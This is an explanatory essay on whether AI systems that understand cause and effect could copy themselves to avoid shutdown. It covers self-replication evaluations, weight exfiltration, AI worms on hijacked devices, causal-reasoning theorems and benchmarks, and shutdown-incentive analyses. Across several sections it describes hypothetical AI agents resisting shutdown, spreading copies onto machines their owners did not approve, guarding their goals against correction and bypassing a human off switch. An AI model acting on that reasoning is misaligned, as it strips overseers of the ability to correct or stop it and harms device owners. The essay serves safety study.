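# Could AI systems that understand cause and effect copy themselves so that they cannot be switched off?

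## The worry, its premises and the terms it uses

In AI research, self-replication means an AI system making a separate, running copy of itself without human help. AI safety researchers care about it mostly because it could make a system harder to switch off. People tend to assume they can deal with a misbehaving program by stopping the computer it runs on, but that assumption is weaker if the program is also running somewhere else.

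The worry is that an AI system which understands cause and effect could work out that people can stop it by shutting down the machines it runs on. If it can also write code and reach a network, it could put copies of itself, or redesigned versions, on many other machines. Shutting down the original would then leave the others running, and perhaps nobody could find and stop them all.

### Where the idea comes from

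The mathematician John von Neumann gave the first detailed account of a self-reproducing machine in lectures in 1948 and 1949. He imagined a machine in a "sea" of spare parts, carrying a memory tape of instructions. The machine followed the instructions to assemble a second machine from the parts, then copied the tape's contents into it. Building the second machine and copying the instructions were separate steps, and the design implied that machines need this separation if their descendants are to evolve.

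In 1995 Robert Epstein, the founder of the Cambridge Center for Behavioral Studies, told *Wired* magazine that a true AI would "want to replicate itself and protect itself", that it would mutate, that copies would split off and replicate through the net, and that there would be "no way to turn them off". The Elon/Pew Predictions Database preserves the passage. A few years earlier, Epstein had organised the contest described in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test*, an early public trial of whether judges could tell computers from people in conversation. He argued that the copies could not be turned off because they would be "moving through wires near the speed of light". This is a weak reason, because a program has to run on a machine and most machines stay in one place. He said "I just know it has to happen" but gave no argument that an AI would want to replicate itself.

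Researchers began testing the idea in 2023. In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, Kinniment and colleagues (2023) used the term "autonomous replication and adaptation" (ARA) for the combined ability to acquire resources, make copies and adjust to new challenges. They worked at ARC Evals, now METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. They built four simple agents from language models and tools and gave them 12 tasks, of which the agents completed only the easiest. Those results are now out of date, and later tests have gone much further, but researchers still use the term and the approach.

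*AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, October 2026) reports on experiments at the AI company Anthropic. Zhou and Freeman think small models may be months away from being able to replicate across cheap connected devices such as TV boxes, and that such a system would be hard to stop because there is "no centralized point to shut off". They expect the number of copies might take days to double, which is far slower than Epstein's speed of light. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested that within a year or sooner AI could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a large set of hijacked devices under common control.

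Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026), a Reuters story, quotes Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, who found "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration" in the research. Other sceptics hold that AI models are too large to move around efficiently and would struggle to find enough computing power. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, thinks the scenario is reasonable to consider and said of its likelihood that "it's not zero, but nor is it guaranteed". These people are partly arguing about different things. Whether models are too big to move is a separate question from whether they would try, so it helps to consider the claims separately.

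### The five premises

1. The system understands what keeps it running and what would stop it.
2. It has a reason to keep people from stopping it.
3. It can make working copies or modified versions of itself.
4. It can place them on machines that its operators do not control.
5. People could not then remove them all.

The conclusion needs all five, and each can fail while the other four hold. In terms of probability, writing P(2 | 1) for the chance that premise 2 is true given that premise 1 is:

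P(all five) = P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1, 2) × P(4 | 1, 2, 3) × P(5 | 1, 2, 3, 4)

The worry requires all five premises to be true, so it cannot be more probable than the least probable of them. The premises are related, so it would be a mistake to estimate each one's probability in isolation and multiply the results. An agent skilled enough to break into a stranger's computer is probably also skilled enough to get a copy of itself running there, and treating these two abilities as independent would make the worry look less probable than it is.

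Here, a system "understands" its off switch if it can predict what pressing the switch would do and use that prediction in choosing its actions. It "has a reason" to avoid shutdown if whatever guides those choices favours outcomes in which it keeps running. Neither term requires the system to be conscious or have feelings.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) divides the subject in a similar way. It reviews published accounts of how humans might lose control of AI and identifies the properties those accounts rely on. Autonomous replication, self-preservation and situational awareness (roughly, a model's knowledge of its own circumstances) are listed separately. A test that finds one of these properties in a model does not show that the model has the others.

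Together, the five premises imply that nobody could stop the system, but not that it would cause a catastrophe. The harm would depend on what the system did. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, points out that some systems capable of ARA might spread widely while remaining far from able to cause large-scale harm.

### What a copy consists of

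A language model, the kind of AI behind today's chatbots, is essentially a very long list of numbers called weights, or parameters. A developer sets them through training, which repeatedly adjusts the numbers until the model gets good at predicting text and at whatever else the developer rewards. Anyone who has the weights can run the model. They are stored in ordinary files, so copying them doesn't require understanding what they contain. The total file size is roughly the number of weights times the storage each one takes. At two bytes per weight, a model with 30 billion weights takes up about 60 gigabytes, and one with 400 billion takes up about 800. Rounding the weights more coarsely makes the files smaller but usually makes the model somewhat worse.

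Inference means running a trained model to produce output. The computer uses the weights to calculate the next fragment of text from the input, adds that fragment to the input and repeats the process. This takes memory and processing power for as long as it continues. Weights stored on a disk do nothing by themselves, however many disks hold them. "Switching off" can therefore mean two things that are easy to confuse. Stopping inference halts the system for now, while deleting the weights also prevents a restart from that disk.

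A model alone only turns input into output. An agent is a model connected to tools so that it can act over many steps. The ordinary software that connects them is called the harness. The harness gives the model a task and reads the reply. If the reply contains a request to run a command or open a web page, the harness carries out the request, adds the result to the model's input and calls the model again. This loop lets a text generator book a flight or repair a program.

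A working copy of an agent therefore needs more than weights. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), a technical report on risks from advanced models, defines self-replication as the unsupervised deployment of a "complete, functional replica" on other machines. The replica consists of the model weights, the application code (called the harness here) and the runtime environment, which is the supporting software that both need. This loosely resembles von Neumann's division between tape and body. The weights, like the tape, are easy to duplicate, while a computer able to run them, like the body, is harder to obtain.

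An agent could also copy only its harness, and the copy would send its text to the same model on the same company's servers. Two agents would then be running, but both would stop if the company cut off their access.

A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another without human action. Conventional worms are small and follow a script their author wrote in advance. The AI worm Zhou and Freeman have in mind would carry its weights with it, or download them from a public site, and run inference on the computers it had taken over. It could also work out how to use an unfamiliar device, which a fixed script cannot do.

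### Who holds the weights

A proprietary model such as Anthropic's Claude runs in data centres that its developer owns or rents. Customers send text over the internet and get text back, but they never receive the weights. An agent that runs on the model does not normally have access to the weights either. To copy itself in full, it would have to get them out past the developer's security, which researchers call self-exfiltration. The developer has something close to a real off switch, because if it stops serving the model, every agent that depends on the service stops too.

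Anyone may download and run the weights of an open-weight model, and its developer has no such switch. An agent running on an open-weight model can download a second copy of its own weights without stealing anything. *The Closing Window* considers a dangerous model whose weights have spread beyond its developer and which is small enough to run on an unmonitored cluster of computers. Preventing people from running it could become effectively impossible. Even if only a limited group had received the weights, checking that no one had passed them on would be extremely difficult.

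So in one sense, open-weight models already can't be recalled, even without self-replication. That is a problem for anyone who wants to withdraw a dangerous model, but a person who downloads a model and runs it at home can also stop it. The worry here is instead about copies on machines whose owners never agreed to run them and may not know they are there.

### How each premise can fail

A very capable system can still lack understanding. A chess program can beat any human player without representing anything about the server it runs on. Language models are a harder case, because their training text contains plenty about servers and how people shut them down. The computer scientist Judea Pearl, a pioneer of the formal study of causation, doubts that they understand cause and effect in the full sense. In Making Sense's *AI and the New Face of Antisemitism* (2026), a podcast interview, Pearl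 holds that they summarise accounts of the world which people have already written, and that more data and computing power will not change this. Pearl also sees no theoretical obstacle to some future AI that takes over. A summary of what people have written may be enough for the premise, since a system can learn from it that a computer stops when someone cuts the power.

A system could also know exactly how its operators would stop it and do nothing to prevent them. The usual argument that it would act is based on instrumental goals, which are goals pursued because they help achieve another goal. An agent that is switched off cannot finish its task, so staying on is an instrumental goal. Developers try to counter this by training for corrigibility, a disposition to accept correction and shutdown by the people responsible for the system. Testing whether a system would resist shutdown requires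 evidence of propensity, meaning how likely it is to use an ability without being told to. If a model copies itself when an experimenter tells it to, that shows ability but is very little evidence of propensity.

People can supply the motive, however. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), by the research group Palisade Research, distinguishes AI agents that replicate on their own initiative from AI worms that humans launch deliberately. A criminal who orders an agent to spread and resist removal gives it the motive that premise 2 requires, so the rest of the argument can hold even if the model has no tendency towards self-preservation. Examples of well-behaved models are therefore weaker grounds for dismissing the worry, at least where the weights are open and a user can retrain the model to remove the good behaviour.

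Copying fails if any of the parts is missing, for example if the weights are out of reach or the new machine has too little memory to run them. The work needed to make a modified version depends greatly on the change. Rewriting a harness is everyday programming, but training a substantially different model takes data and a lot of computing power. A system that can rewrite its harness may be far from able to train such a model.

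The copy then needs a machine to run on. In February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report 2026* noted that models could not reliably pass the identity checks of cloud companies, which rent out computing power. An agent that hijacks devices avoids those checks, but it still has to move the weights. In *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, cybersecurity experts told Live Science that this is the biggest practical obstacle, because sending hundreds of gigabytes across a monitored company network would probably generate a lot of suspicious traffic. This is a good objection for the largest models, but a weaker one for the models of 30 billion weights or fewer that Zhou and Freeman tested. Those models can do many of the separate steps of replication but still make mistakes when they have to combine them. For now, the models that are easiest to move are also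 the most likely to fail at copying themselves, though Zhou and Freeman expect that to change quickly.

If copies do end up running on strangers' machines, whether people could remove them all depends on institutions as much as on AI. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) grants that the off switch is a practical safeguard for a model on known infrastructure, where operators can disconnect it, revoke its permissions or shut down the hardware. The argument that people could simply switch an AI off assumes that someone notices the danger in time, that the activity stays on components people can reach, and that interrupting it does not create a worse hazard. Premise 5 is true only if at least one of those assumptions is false.

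An AI system that runs on many computers can still be switched off if one company owns them all, though it might take a while. Strong AI systems already run across multiple computers, so there is "no single plug to pull", according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). The Palisade paper describes a harder case, a scattered population of agents "that no one owns and no one can easily shut down". That description does not rule out shutting them down, and defenders would not have to catch every copy at once. If they could keep removing copies faster than the remaining ones made new ones, the population would shrink. How hard it would be to deal with the last few would depend on how well they could hide and whether they could start spreading again.

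## What it means for a machine to understand cause and effect

Premise 1 is that the system understands what keeps it running and what would stop it, meaning it can predict what pressing its off switch would do. A system can forecast a stream of data almost perfectly and still be wrong about what would happen if someone intervened. Judea Pearl's theory of causation precisely defines the difference between forecasting data and predicting the effect of an intervention.

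### Seeing, doing and imagining

Pearl sorts questions about the world into three levels, which he calls the ladder of causation. He uses smoking as an example to explain them in The Peterman Post's podcast interview *Turing Award Winner*.

- **Association:** How long do heavy smokers tend to live? Anyone with enough records can answer this by counting.
- **Intervention:** How long would you live if someone forced you to smoke five packs a day? Records alone can mislead here, because people who choose to smoke may differ from other people in ways that also affect their health.
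- **Counterfactual:** An alert 80-year-old has smoked five packs a day. Would he be as alert if he had never smoked? His survival is evidence about his body, and a good answer has to use it.

In general, nobody can answer a question on one level using only information from the levels below.

A structural causal model is the tool for answering such questions. It lists the variables that matter and gives each one a rule for computing its value from its direct causes and a random term. The rules run only from cause to effect. Pearl compares them to assignment in a computer program, where copying A into B changes B but not A.

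Suppose a machine runs 90% of the time and has a lamp that is lit exactly when it runs. The model has two rules:

running := yes with probability 0.9, otherwise no

lit := running

Seeing the lamp lit makes it certain that the machine is running, so P(running | lit) = 1. Suppose someone wires the lamp to a battery so that it is always on. Pearl writes this as do(lit). The do-operator replaces a variable's rule with a fixed value, so the lamp's rule becomes "lit := yes" and the machine's rule stays the same. The machine still runs 90% of the time, so P(running | do(lit)) = 0.9.

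A system that knew only the association between the lamp and the machine would mistake the lamp for the switch, so it would protect the lamp if it were told to keep the machine running.

A dark lamp separates all three levels:

| Level | Question | Probability that the machine runs |
|---|---|---|
| Association | You see that the lamp is dark. Is the machine running? | 0 |
| Intervention | You unscrew the bulb without checking whether it was lit. Is the machine running? | 0.9 |
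| Counterfactual | You saw the lamp lit. If you had unscrewed the bulb, would the machine have been running? | 1 |

In a different machine, the lamp really is the switch. Someone turns the lamp on 90% of the time, and the machine runs exactly when the lamp is lit. A person who only watched would see the same pattern as before, with lamp and machine on together 90% of the time and off together the rest. But forcing this lamp on would always make the machine run. Watching alone cannot tell the two machines apart. An observer has to intervene, make some extra assumption or ask somebody who knows. Language models do roughly the last of these.

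### What robust performance requires

Many AI systems do well without anyone building a causal model into them. But Richens and Everitt (2024) proved in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* that a system must have a causal model to achieve one demanding kind of competence.

In their set-up, the environment is a collection of variables connected by cause and effect. The agent sees some of them and makes a single decision, and a utility function scores the result. One of their examples is a doctor judging a patient's risk from symptoms. They assume that the decision doesn't change the parts of the environment that affect the score. They also assume that the best decision depends on how the environment behaves, because otherwise an agent could do well by always making the same choice.

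Then the environment shifts. Someone might fix a variable at some value, add a constant to it, swap yes for no, or do one of these things with some probability. The agent knows which shift has happened but cannot retrain. Its regret is the gap between its average score and the best achievable one. The theorem is about agents whose regret stays below some bound δ under every such shift to any variable.

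Richens and Everitt proved that if an agent has zero regret, its decisions under all these shifts determine the true causal model of everything that affects the score. From those decisions, an observer could work out which variables cause which, and with what probabilities, even for variables the agent never sees. Exceptions, such as a variable that changes how widely the score varies but never its average, require finely tuned numbers.

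The proof relies on finding the points at which the agent's decision changes. In the lamp machine example, an agent that can't see the lamp is offered a bet that wins 1 if the machine is running and loses 19 if it isn't. The bet is worth taking only if the probability that the machine is running is above 0.95. Left alone, the machine runs 90% of the time, so a good agent declines. The agent is then told that someone will force the machine on with probability q and otherwise leave it alone. The probability that it is running becomes 0.9 + 0.1q, so the best choice changes from declining to accepting at q = 0.5. An observer who knows the stakes and sees where the decision changes can calculate that the machine runs 90% of the time when left alone.

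The agent's bets also reveal the direction of causation. If the agent is told that someone has forced the lamp on and it declines the bet, its behaviour fits a lamp that is only an indicator. If it accepts, its behaviour fits a lamp that works as the switch.

An imperfect agent's decisions allow only a less precise estimate. If the agent may fall short of the best choice by up to 0.1, its decision could switch anywhere between q = 0.45 and q = 0.55, and the observer's estimate would fall between about 0.89 and 0.91. Doubling the permitted shortfall roughly doubles that range. Richens and Everitt proved more generally that when regret is small, the bound on the error in each reconstructed probability grows in proportion to δ, and the reconstruction may miss weak causal links. They also proved the converse, that an accurate enough causal model is sufficient for low regret.

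These are strong assumptions. No real system handles every possible shift in every variable around it, though Richens and Everitt expect that an agent that handles fewer shifts would still have some causal knowledge. The assumption that decisions don't change the environment is a bigger problem here, because an agent that copies itself onto other machines is changing its environment. Richens and Everitt thought this assumption mainly simplified the proofs. According to *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026), Ceriscioli and Mohan extended the result in 2025 to sequences of decisions that do change the environment.

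### Agents that pursue goals over many steps

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) considers agents that act on the world from the start. Their environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can always see the current one. It can reach any state from any other, and the probability that a given action leads from one state to another never changes. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between such sequences. The agent must be competent, meaning that for every goal of up to n sub-goals, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance.

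They proved that the behaviour of any such agent contains a world model, here meaning an estimate of where each action leads from each state. If P is the true probability of some transition, the error in the estimate is limited by:

|estimate − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Suppose a transition has a true probability of 0.9 and an agent achieves at least 90% of the best possible success rate. If the agent can do this for goals of up to 50 sub-goals, the error in its model's estimate of that probability is at most about 0.064. With 200 sub-goals, the error is at most about 0.032. So an agent that is reliable over longer tasks must have a more accurate model, although the model may still lack rare transitions.

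The method offers the agent either-or goals. The option it pursues is evidence of which is more likely to succeed, and with enough of these choices, researchers can estimate the probabilities closely. Richens and colleagues tried this on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The estimates had low average error even though the agents failed completely at some goals, a case the theorem doesn't cover.

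The result doesn't apply to agents that look only one step ahead. Richens and colleagues showed that such an agent can choose perfectly among immediate outcomes even if its behaviour contains no information about the transition probabilities. Whether an agent is exempt depends on what it can achieve rather than how it produces its output. A language model generates one fragment of text at a time, but an agent built on it isn't exempt if the agent can reliably complete long tasks. Setting up a copy on another machine takes many steps, so a system that could do this in varied circumstances probably isn't exempt.

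*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and to worlds they can only partly see. The estimates are less precise when the agent acts at random. If every state looks the same to the agent, its behaviour may reveal nothing about the transitions.

Both of the original theorems establish that the information is present in the agent's behaviour, but not that the agent uses it to plan. An enormous table listing the right action for every situation would satisfy the assumptions without any planning.

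The 2025 world model also contains less causal knowledge than the 2024 one. It predicts what follows an action, but it doesn't necessarily identify which of two simultaneous changes causes the other. Even its predictions about actions can mislead. If doctors give a strong drug mainly to their sickest patients, death may follow the drug more often without the drug causing it. Kori and Russo (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models*, explain that such a prediction counts as a prediction about do(action) if the actions were random, or more generally if nothing unmeasured influenced both the action and the outcome. They point out that much of what researchers call a world model only models transitions.

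### Causal understanding without a separate technology

Some researchers and companies build explicit causal models into their software and call the result "causal AI". The worry about self-copying systems may not depend on this technology succeeding, because the theorems apply to any agent that is competent enough, whatever its design or training. If developers keep trying to build agents that work in unfamiliar conditions, those agents may acquire causal knowledge as they become more competent.

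Richens and Everitt note, however, that rewarding an agent for good results doesn't guarantee that it will learn a causal model. If its training gives it no way to tell the lamp from the switch, it can't learn the difference. The theorems also don't show whether any existing system is robust enough for them to apply.

The causal knowledge in the 2024 theorem is about variables that affect the agent's score. An agent that repairs software in all sorts of conditions must have something like a causal model of software, but that model includes the agent's own off switch only if being switched off affects how well the agent does. Being switched off hardly affects the performance of an agent that answers questions in a few seconds, but it does affect that of an agent that works for days on machines that people may restart.

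### Pearl's view of language models

Pearl's opinion has changed over the years. In May 2018, he said in Quanta Magazine's *To Build Truly Intelligent Machines, Teach Them Cause and Effect* that the achievements of deep learning, the technique behind today's language models, "amount to just curve fitting". He thought such systems were stuck at association. He expected that in perhaps ten years people would program models of reality into machines, and that machines would later develop such models themselves.

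In *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality* (Mackenzie, 2023), an interview from September 2023, Pearl said ChatGPT had made him reconsider his proof that observational data can't answer causal questions. The proof still holds for raw data, but a language model learns from text that contains many statements by people about interventions and counterfactuals. Pearl had given ChatGPT a puzzle in which two riflemen both fire at a prisoner on a captain's signal, and asked whether the prisoner would have lived if one of them had held his fire. After some prompting, ChatGPT correctly answered that the other shot would have killed him. Pearl still maintained that it had no causal model and would need prompting from scratch on a medical problem with the same structure.

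He gave a slightly higher rating to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by acting and receiving rewards. He put it at "level one and three-fourths" because such a system can compare moves it has tried but can't infer the effect of an untried move or of two moves together.

Pearl has doubts about language models, but he still worries about AI. In 2023 he said that a much more powerful machine might decide to dominate the world. On Making Sense in January 2026, he said he could not imagine an architecture that would assure alignment with human survival, because an intelligent system has to play with its environment to understand it, as a baby does with toys, and people are part of that environment. He thinks a machine that combined a language model's abilities with proper reasoning about interventions and counterfactuals could reach human-level general intelligence. He is therefore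 sceptical about only one route to such a machine, and anyone who cites him to dismiss the worry as a whole leaves out his concerns about more capable systems.

He also told The Peterman Post that a system could be tested by giving it raw data and some experiments to run, without articles in which people have already interpreted the data, and seeing whether it can work as a scientist. He thought current language models would fail this test.

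### What tests of language models have found

Most tests have been easier than that, and some have measured the wrong thing. One of the best known is CLadder, a program released in 2023 that generates yes-or-no questions about causes and probabilities. For *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) used it to generate nearly 10,000 questions. OpenAI's GPT-4 answered 71.0% correctly, and the later GPT-5.5, when allowed to reason first, answered 94.7% correctly. But a random forest, a simple statistical classifier, scored 86.8% using only surface features such as the question's length, certain phrases and which of two numbers was larger, so a high score does not by itself show that a model understands cause and effect.

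Many of the questions about the effect of a treatment can be answered by comparing the first two probabilities and ignoring the rest of the text. When Clarke and colleagues removed the description of the causal structure and background conditions, the accuracy of five leading models fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. When they removed numbers essential to the calculation, the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance. The models might partly have been guessing from the everyday stories in the questions. That would be a kind of causal knowledge, but not the calculation that the test was meant to measure.

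Clarke and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the models saw CLadder questions in training. On CounterBench, a similar test from another group, the GPT models scored between 48.6% and 52.2%, and guessing would give 50%. But the random forest scored 79.1%, so CounterBench seems to have surface patterns too. A low score on it is therefore fairly weak evidence that a model can't reason about causes.

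In *METER* (2026), a test of causal questions about a given context, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 81.92% on interventions and 73.05% on counterfactuals, while humans averaged 92.8% and 91.0%. The model's score dropped more than the humans' between interventions and counterfactuals, as Pearl's ladder would predict. *The Illusion of What If* (2026) used open-ended questions, in which the model has to trace the consequences of a changed fact at length. GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 did best, but every model was far from perfect. Models did better on scientific and technical scenarios, where the mechanisms are more stable. Questions about how computers work are presumably among these easier ones.

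Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *ACED*, came closest to Pearl's own test. They simulated failing production systems, such as greenhouses and data centres, and gave each agent 15 experiments to find a fix, with about 25 controls to choose from. They kept the names and units realistic but assigned the causal roles at random, so an agent couldn't rely on what it had read. To pass, an agent had to recover at least 90% of the best possible improvement and give a largely correct account of the causes.

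OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed in 43% of cases, GPT-6.1 Sol in 32% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in 17%. Every open-weight model passed in less than 4%. But when the question specified which causal comparison to make, many of the models scored close to 100%. Much of the difficulty was in deciding what to test and finding the right dose or combination.

Pearl's prediction therefore looks too pessimistic for the best models, which sometimes find causes by experiment. But they aren't impressive experimenters. GPT-6 Astra found a working fix in 53% of cases, including those where its explanation was wrong, while a short script that ranked the controls by correlation and then tested them found one in 51%. Some failures were partly due to poor note-keeping, because agents normally saw only their latest result and their own notes. When shown the full history, GPT-6 Astra raised its pass rate from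 41% in its first run to 56%, and the open-weight Qwen3.8-27B went from 4% to 19%. Improving the harness can therefore make a model look considerably better at causal reasoning.

### Whether the worry needs causal understanding

Computer worms were spreading long before any program had a real causal model, because the people who wrote them understood cause and effect. So the feared outcome, hard-to-remove copies on many machines, doesn't strictly require a program that has this understanding. If language models turned out to be incapable of causal reasoning, this particular argument would fail, but people could still build programs that spread.

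Premise 1 is also fairly easy to satisfy, since a model can learn from text that cutting the power stops a computer. This knowledge is second-hand, but that makes little practical difference as long as circumstances resemble the ones people have written about.

Deeper understanding would matter when familiar methods fail, because a system with a causal model could predict the effects of actions that neither it nor anyone else had tried, and could change its plan.

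An agent that keeps running after a shutdown command can learn that the command failed, but it can't learn from its own permanent shutdown. A large population of varied copies could adapt without any understanding, because the copies that happened to escape removal would be the ones left to multiply. But a single system that foresees its first shutdown has to rely on what people have written or on its own model. Whether it would act on that prediction depends on its incentives, which causal understanding alone doesn't supply.

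In the ACED tests, no model fixed more than 6% of the cases in which two independent causes each explained part of the problem. An AI system trying to avoid being switched off might have similar trouble, because operators can often stop it in several independent ways and blocking one of them would achieve little. The comparison is loose, since the ACED agents had to discover everything by experiment, while descriptions of how data centres work are easy to find.

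No published study appears to have measured causal understanding and self-replication in the same systems. Chen and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.6 and the open-weight Qwen3.6-27B on causal questions, and other researchers happen to have tested both models for replication. On the main set of causal questions, Opus 4.6 scored 71% to 77% depending on the harness, and Qwen3.6-27B scored 70% to 76%. Two models with such similar scores can't show whether better causal reasoning goes with better replication. To find out, researchers would need to test a wide range of models on both and check whether the causal scores still predicted replication after controlling for general programming skill.

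## Why a system that understands being switched off might act to prevent it

A program that forecasts electricity demand could model its own building's power supply well and still do nothing to protect that supply. Being able to predict a shutdown doesn't give a system a reason to prevent it. Premise 2 is that the system has such a reason.

In a 1951 radio talk, Alan Turing suggested that people might keep intelligent machines subservient "by turning off the power at strategic moments". *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) quotes the talk and examines when a machine would let people switch it off.

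### The argument from instrumental goals

The standard argument comes from the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro, who published it in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who stated it more carefully in 2012. It doesn't assume any fear of death. Spelled out, it goes roughly like this:

1. The system has a goal and chooses actions according to how well they serve it.
2. For most goals, the system is more likely to succeed if it keeps running.
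3. The system can foresee a shutdown and can do something to make it less likely.
4. Nothing else that guides its choices outweighs the benefit of doing so.
5. Therefore, it acts to make shutdown less likely.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell sums up the argument by saying that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. A robot built only to fetch coffee places no value on its own survival, but it can't deliver the coffee if someone unplugs it, so it has a reason to prevent that.

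If all that matters is that the coffee arrives, a robot also has a reason to copy itself, because an exact copy can bring the coffee if the original is switched off. Suppose people stop each robot with probability 0.3, independently of the others. One robot fails to finish 30% of the time, but three robots all fail only 2.7% of the time. The extra robots don't help if a single command stops all three.

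A redesigned version is less reliable insurance, because it might pursue a different goal. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (*Corrigibility*, 2015) point out that an agent usually has a reason to preserve its goal as well as itself, since a future version with a different goal would do less to achieve the present one. For the same reason, it has an incentive to resist people who want to correct its goal.

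Hadfield-Menell and colleagues cite a 2015 interview with Yann LeCun, who then led Facebook's AI research, for the view that an AI has no reason to resist shutdown unless someone explicitly programs it to preserve itself. LeCun is right that intelligence alone doesn't produce a survival drive. A system can be very good at planning and have a goal that shutdown wouldn't affect, such as answering one question and then stopping.

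But the argument depends on the system having a goal that takes time to achieve, not a survival drive. People build agents to pursue such goals, so LeCun's objection is much weaker for agents.

Step 4 is more doubtful. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that a system may have many goals, and one may be to respect what people want. Staying on could help with one goal and still be a bad choice overall. Nobody can infer that the system would resist without knowing its goals and their weights.

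Thorstad makes a similar objection to a theorem that the philosopher Elliott Thornley published in 2024. Thornley considers an agent that can press its own shutdown button, leave it alone or prevent someone else from pressing it. If the agent expects better results with the button unpressed, it will reliably choose to prevent the press. The theorem assumes, among other things, that the agent cares about the results of its actions but not about whether it tampered with the button. Thorstad replies that a request to stop can change the agent's preferences. His dog would rather eat something disgusting off the pavement than leave it, but drops it when asked. A request is also evidence, since the people making it may know about some harm that the agent has missed.

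This reply works only if the agent gives enough weight to human wishes, or to the harms that people warn it about. Thorstad thinks it would be a big leap to assume an agent cares so little about these that it would cause an existential catastrophe despite an emphatic warning. That seems reasonable, but premise 2 also covers much smaller stakes. An agent that would stop to avoid killing everyone might still evade a shutdown that only interrupted its work, especially if nobody had explained the reason.

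Another argument starts from our ignorance of what goals training produces. Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar (2023) assume that a system is equally likely to learn any goal that fits its behaviour in training. In an unfamiliar situation with one way to shut down and many ways to carry on, most of those goals would lead it to carry on. Thorstad objects that this ignores how well models generalise. For example, a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is also unlikely to steal an albino one. This refutes the assumption of equal likelihood, but it is less reassuring if training included few examples of shutdown requests, and Thorstad agrees that adding more would be sensible.

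### Incentives in a causal diagram

The argument from instrumental goals does not precisely define what counts as a reason to control something. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) gives a precise definition using causal influence diagrams. These are causal models in which arrows run from causes to effects, one variable is the agent's decision, and at least one other is its utility, the score it is trying to maximise. The decision has no fixed rule until the agent chooses one.

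They define an *instrumental control incentive* with a thought experiment. Suppose an agent already acts optimally, but could also choose how its decision affected a variable X without changing the decision's other effects. If that choice would change its expected score, the agent has an instrumental control incentive on X.

Suppose an agent is scored on how many files it repairs overnight. It repairs ten if it runs until morning and four if its operators stop it at midnight, which they do with probability 0.3, so its expected score is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 = 8.2. If one available action guaranteed that it ran until morning, that action would raise the expected score to 10, considering only its effect on whether the agent keeps running. The agent therefore has an instrumental control incentive on its own shutdown.

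The agent might still leave the shutdown alone. If preventing it took as long as repairing two files, the total would be 8, which is worse than 8.2. If it took only as long as repairing one file, the total would be 9 and the agent would prevent the shutdown. An incentive in this technical sense means that control would be useful, and whether the agent takes control depends on how much repair time it would lose by doing so.

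Everitt and colleagues proved that the diagram alone shows where such an incentive is possible. There must be a path of arrows from the decision to X and from X to the score:

decision → still running after midnight → files repaired

If there is no such path, no choice of numbers can create the incentive. If there is one, at least some numbers will.

A designer can therefore remove the incentive by breaking either link. Breaking the link between the decision and the shutdown is a matter of security, because nothing the agent does can be allowed to affect whether it keeps running. Breaking the link between the shutdown and the score requires changing the agent's objective. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a system that recommends posts and is scored on users' clicks. It could raise its score by changing users' opinions so that they click more predictably. If it is instead scored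 on the clicks that a separate model predicts users would make with their original opinions, it gains nothing by changing those opinions. Similarly, the file-repair agent could be scored only on the files it repaired before midnight, though it would then have no incentive to do anything useful afterwards.

Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the method has limits. A diagram doesn't show how strong an incentive is, and whoever draws it must already know the causal relationships. Language models are harder to diagram because developers know what they rewarded in training but can't be sure what goal the trained model pursues, or whether it consistently pursues one. The diagrams are more useful for finding flaws in a design than for predicting what a particular chatbot will do.

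### The off-switch game

Both approaches so far treat the human as an obstacle. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues asked what happens if the machine's goal is to do what is best for the human but it isn't sure what that is. In their game, a robot can act at once and bypass the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human decide whether to switch the robot off.

Suppose the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. The robot doesn't know which, but the human does.

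- Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.
- Switching itself off is worth 0.
- Deferring to a human who always judges rightly is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because the human allows the good action and stops the bad one.

The robot does best by leaving the off switch alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that this holds in general if the human is perfectly rational. Deferring to the human is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad, because the human's decision gives the robot information it would otherwise lack.

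People make mistakes, however. If the human errs with probability *e*, blocking good actions and allowing bad ones equally often, deferring is worth:

0.6 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.4 × 10 × *e* = 6 − 10*e*

Deferring is worth more than 2 only while *e* is below 0.4. If the human is wrong half the time, deferring is worth 1, so a robot that wants to help would bypass the switch.

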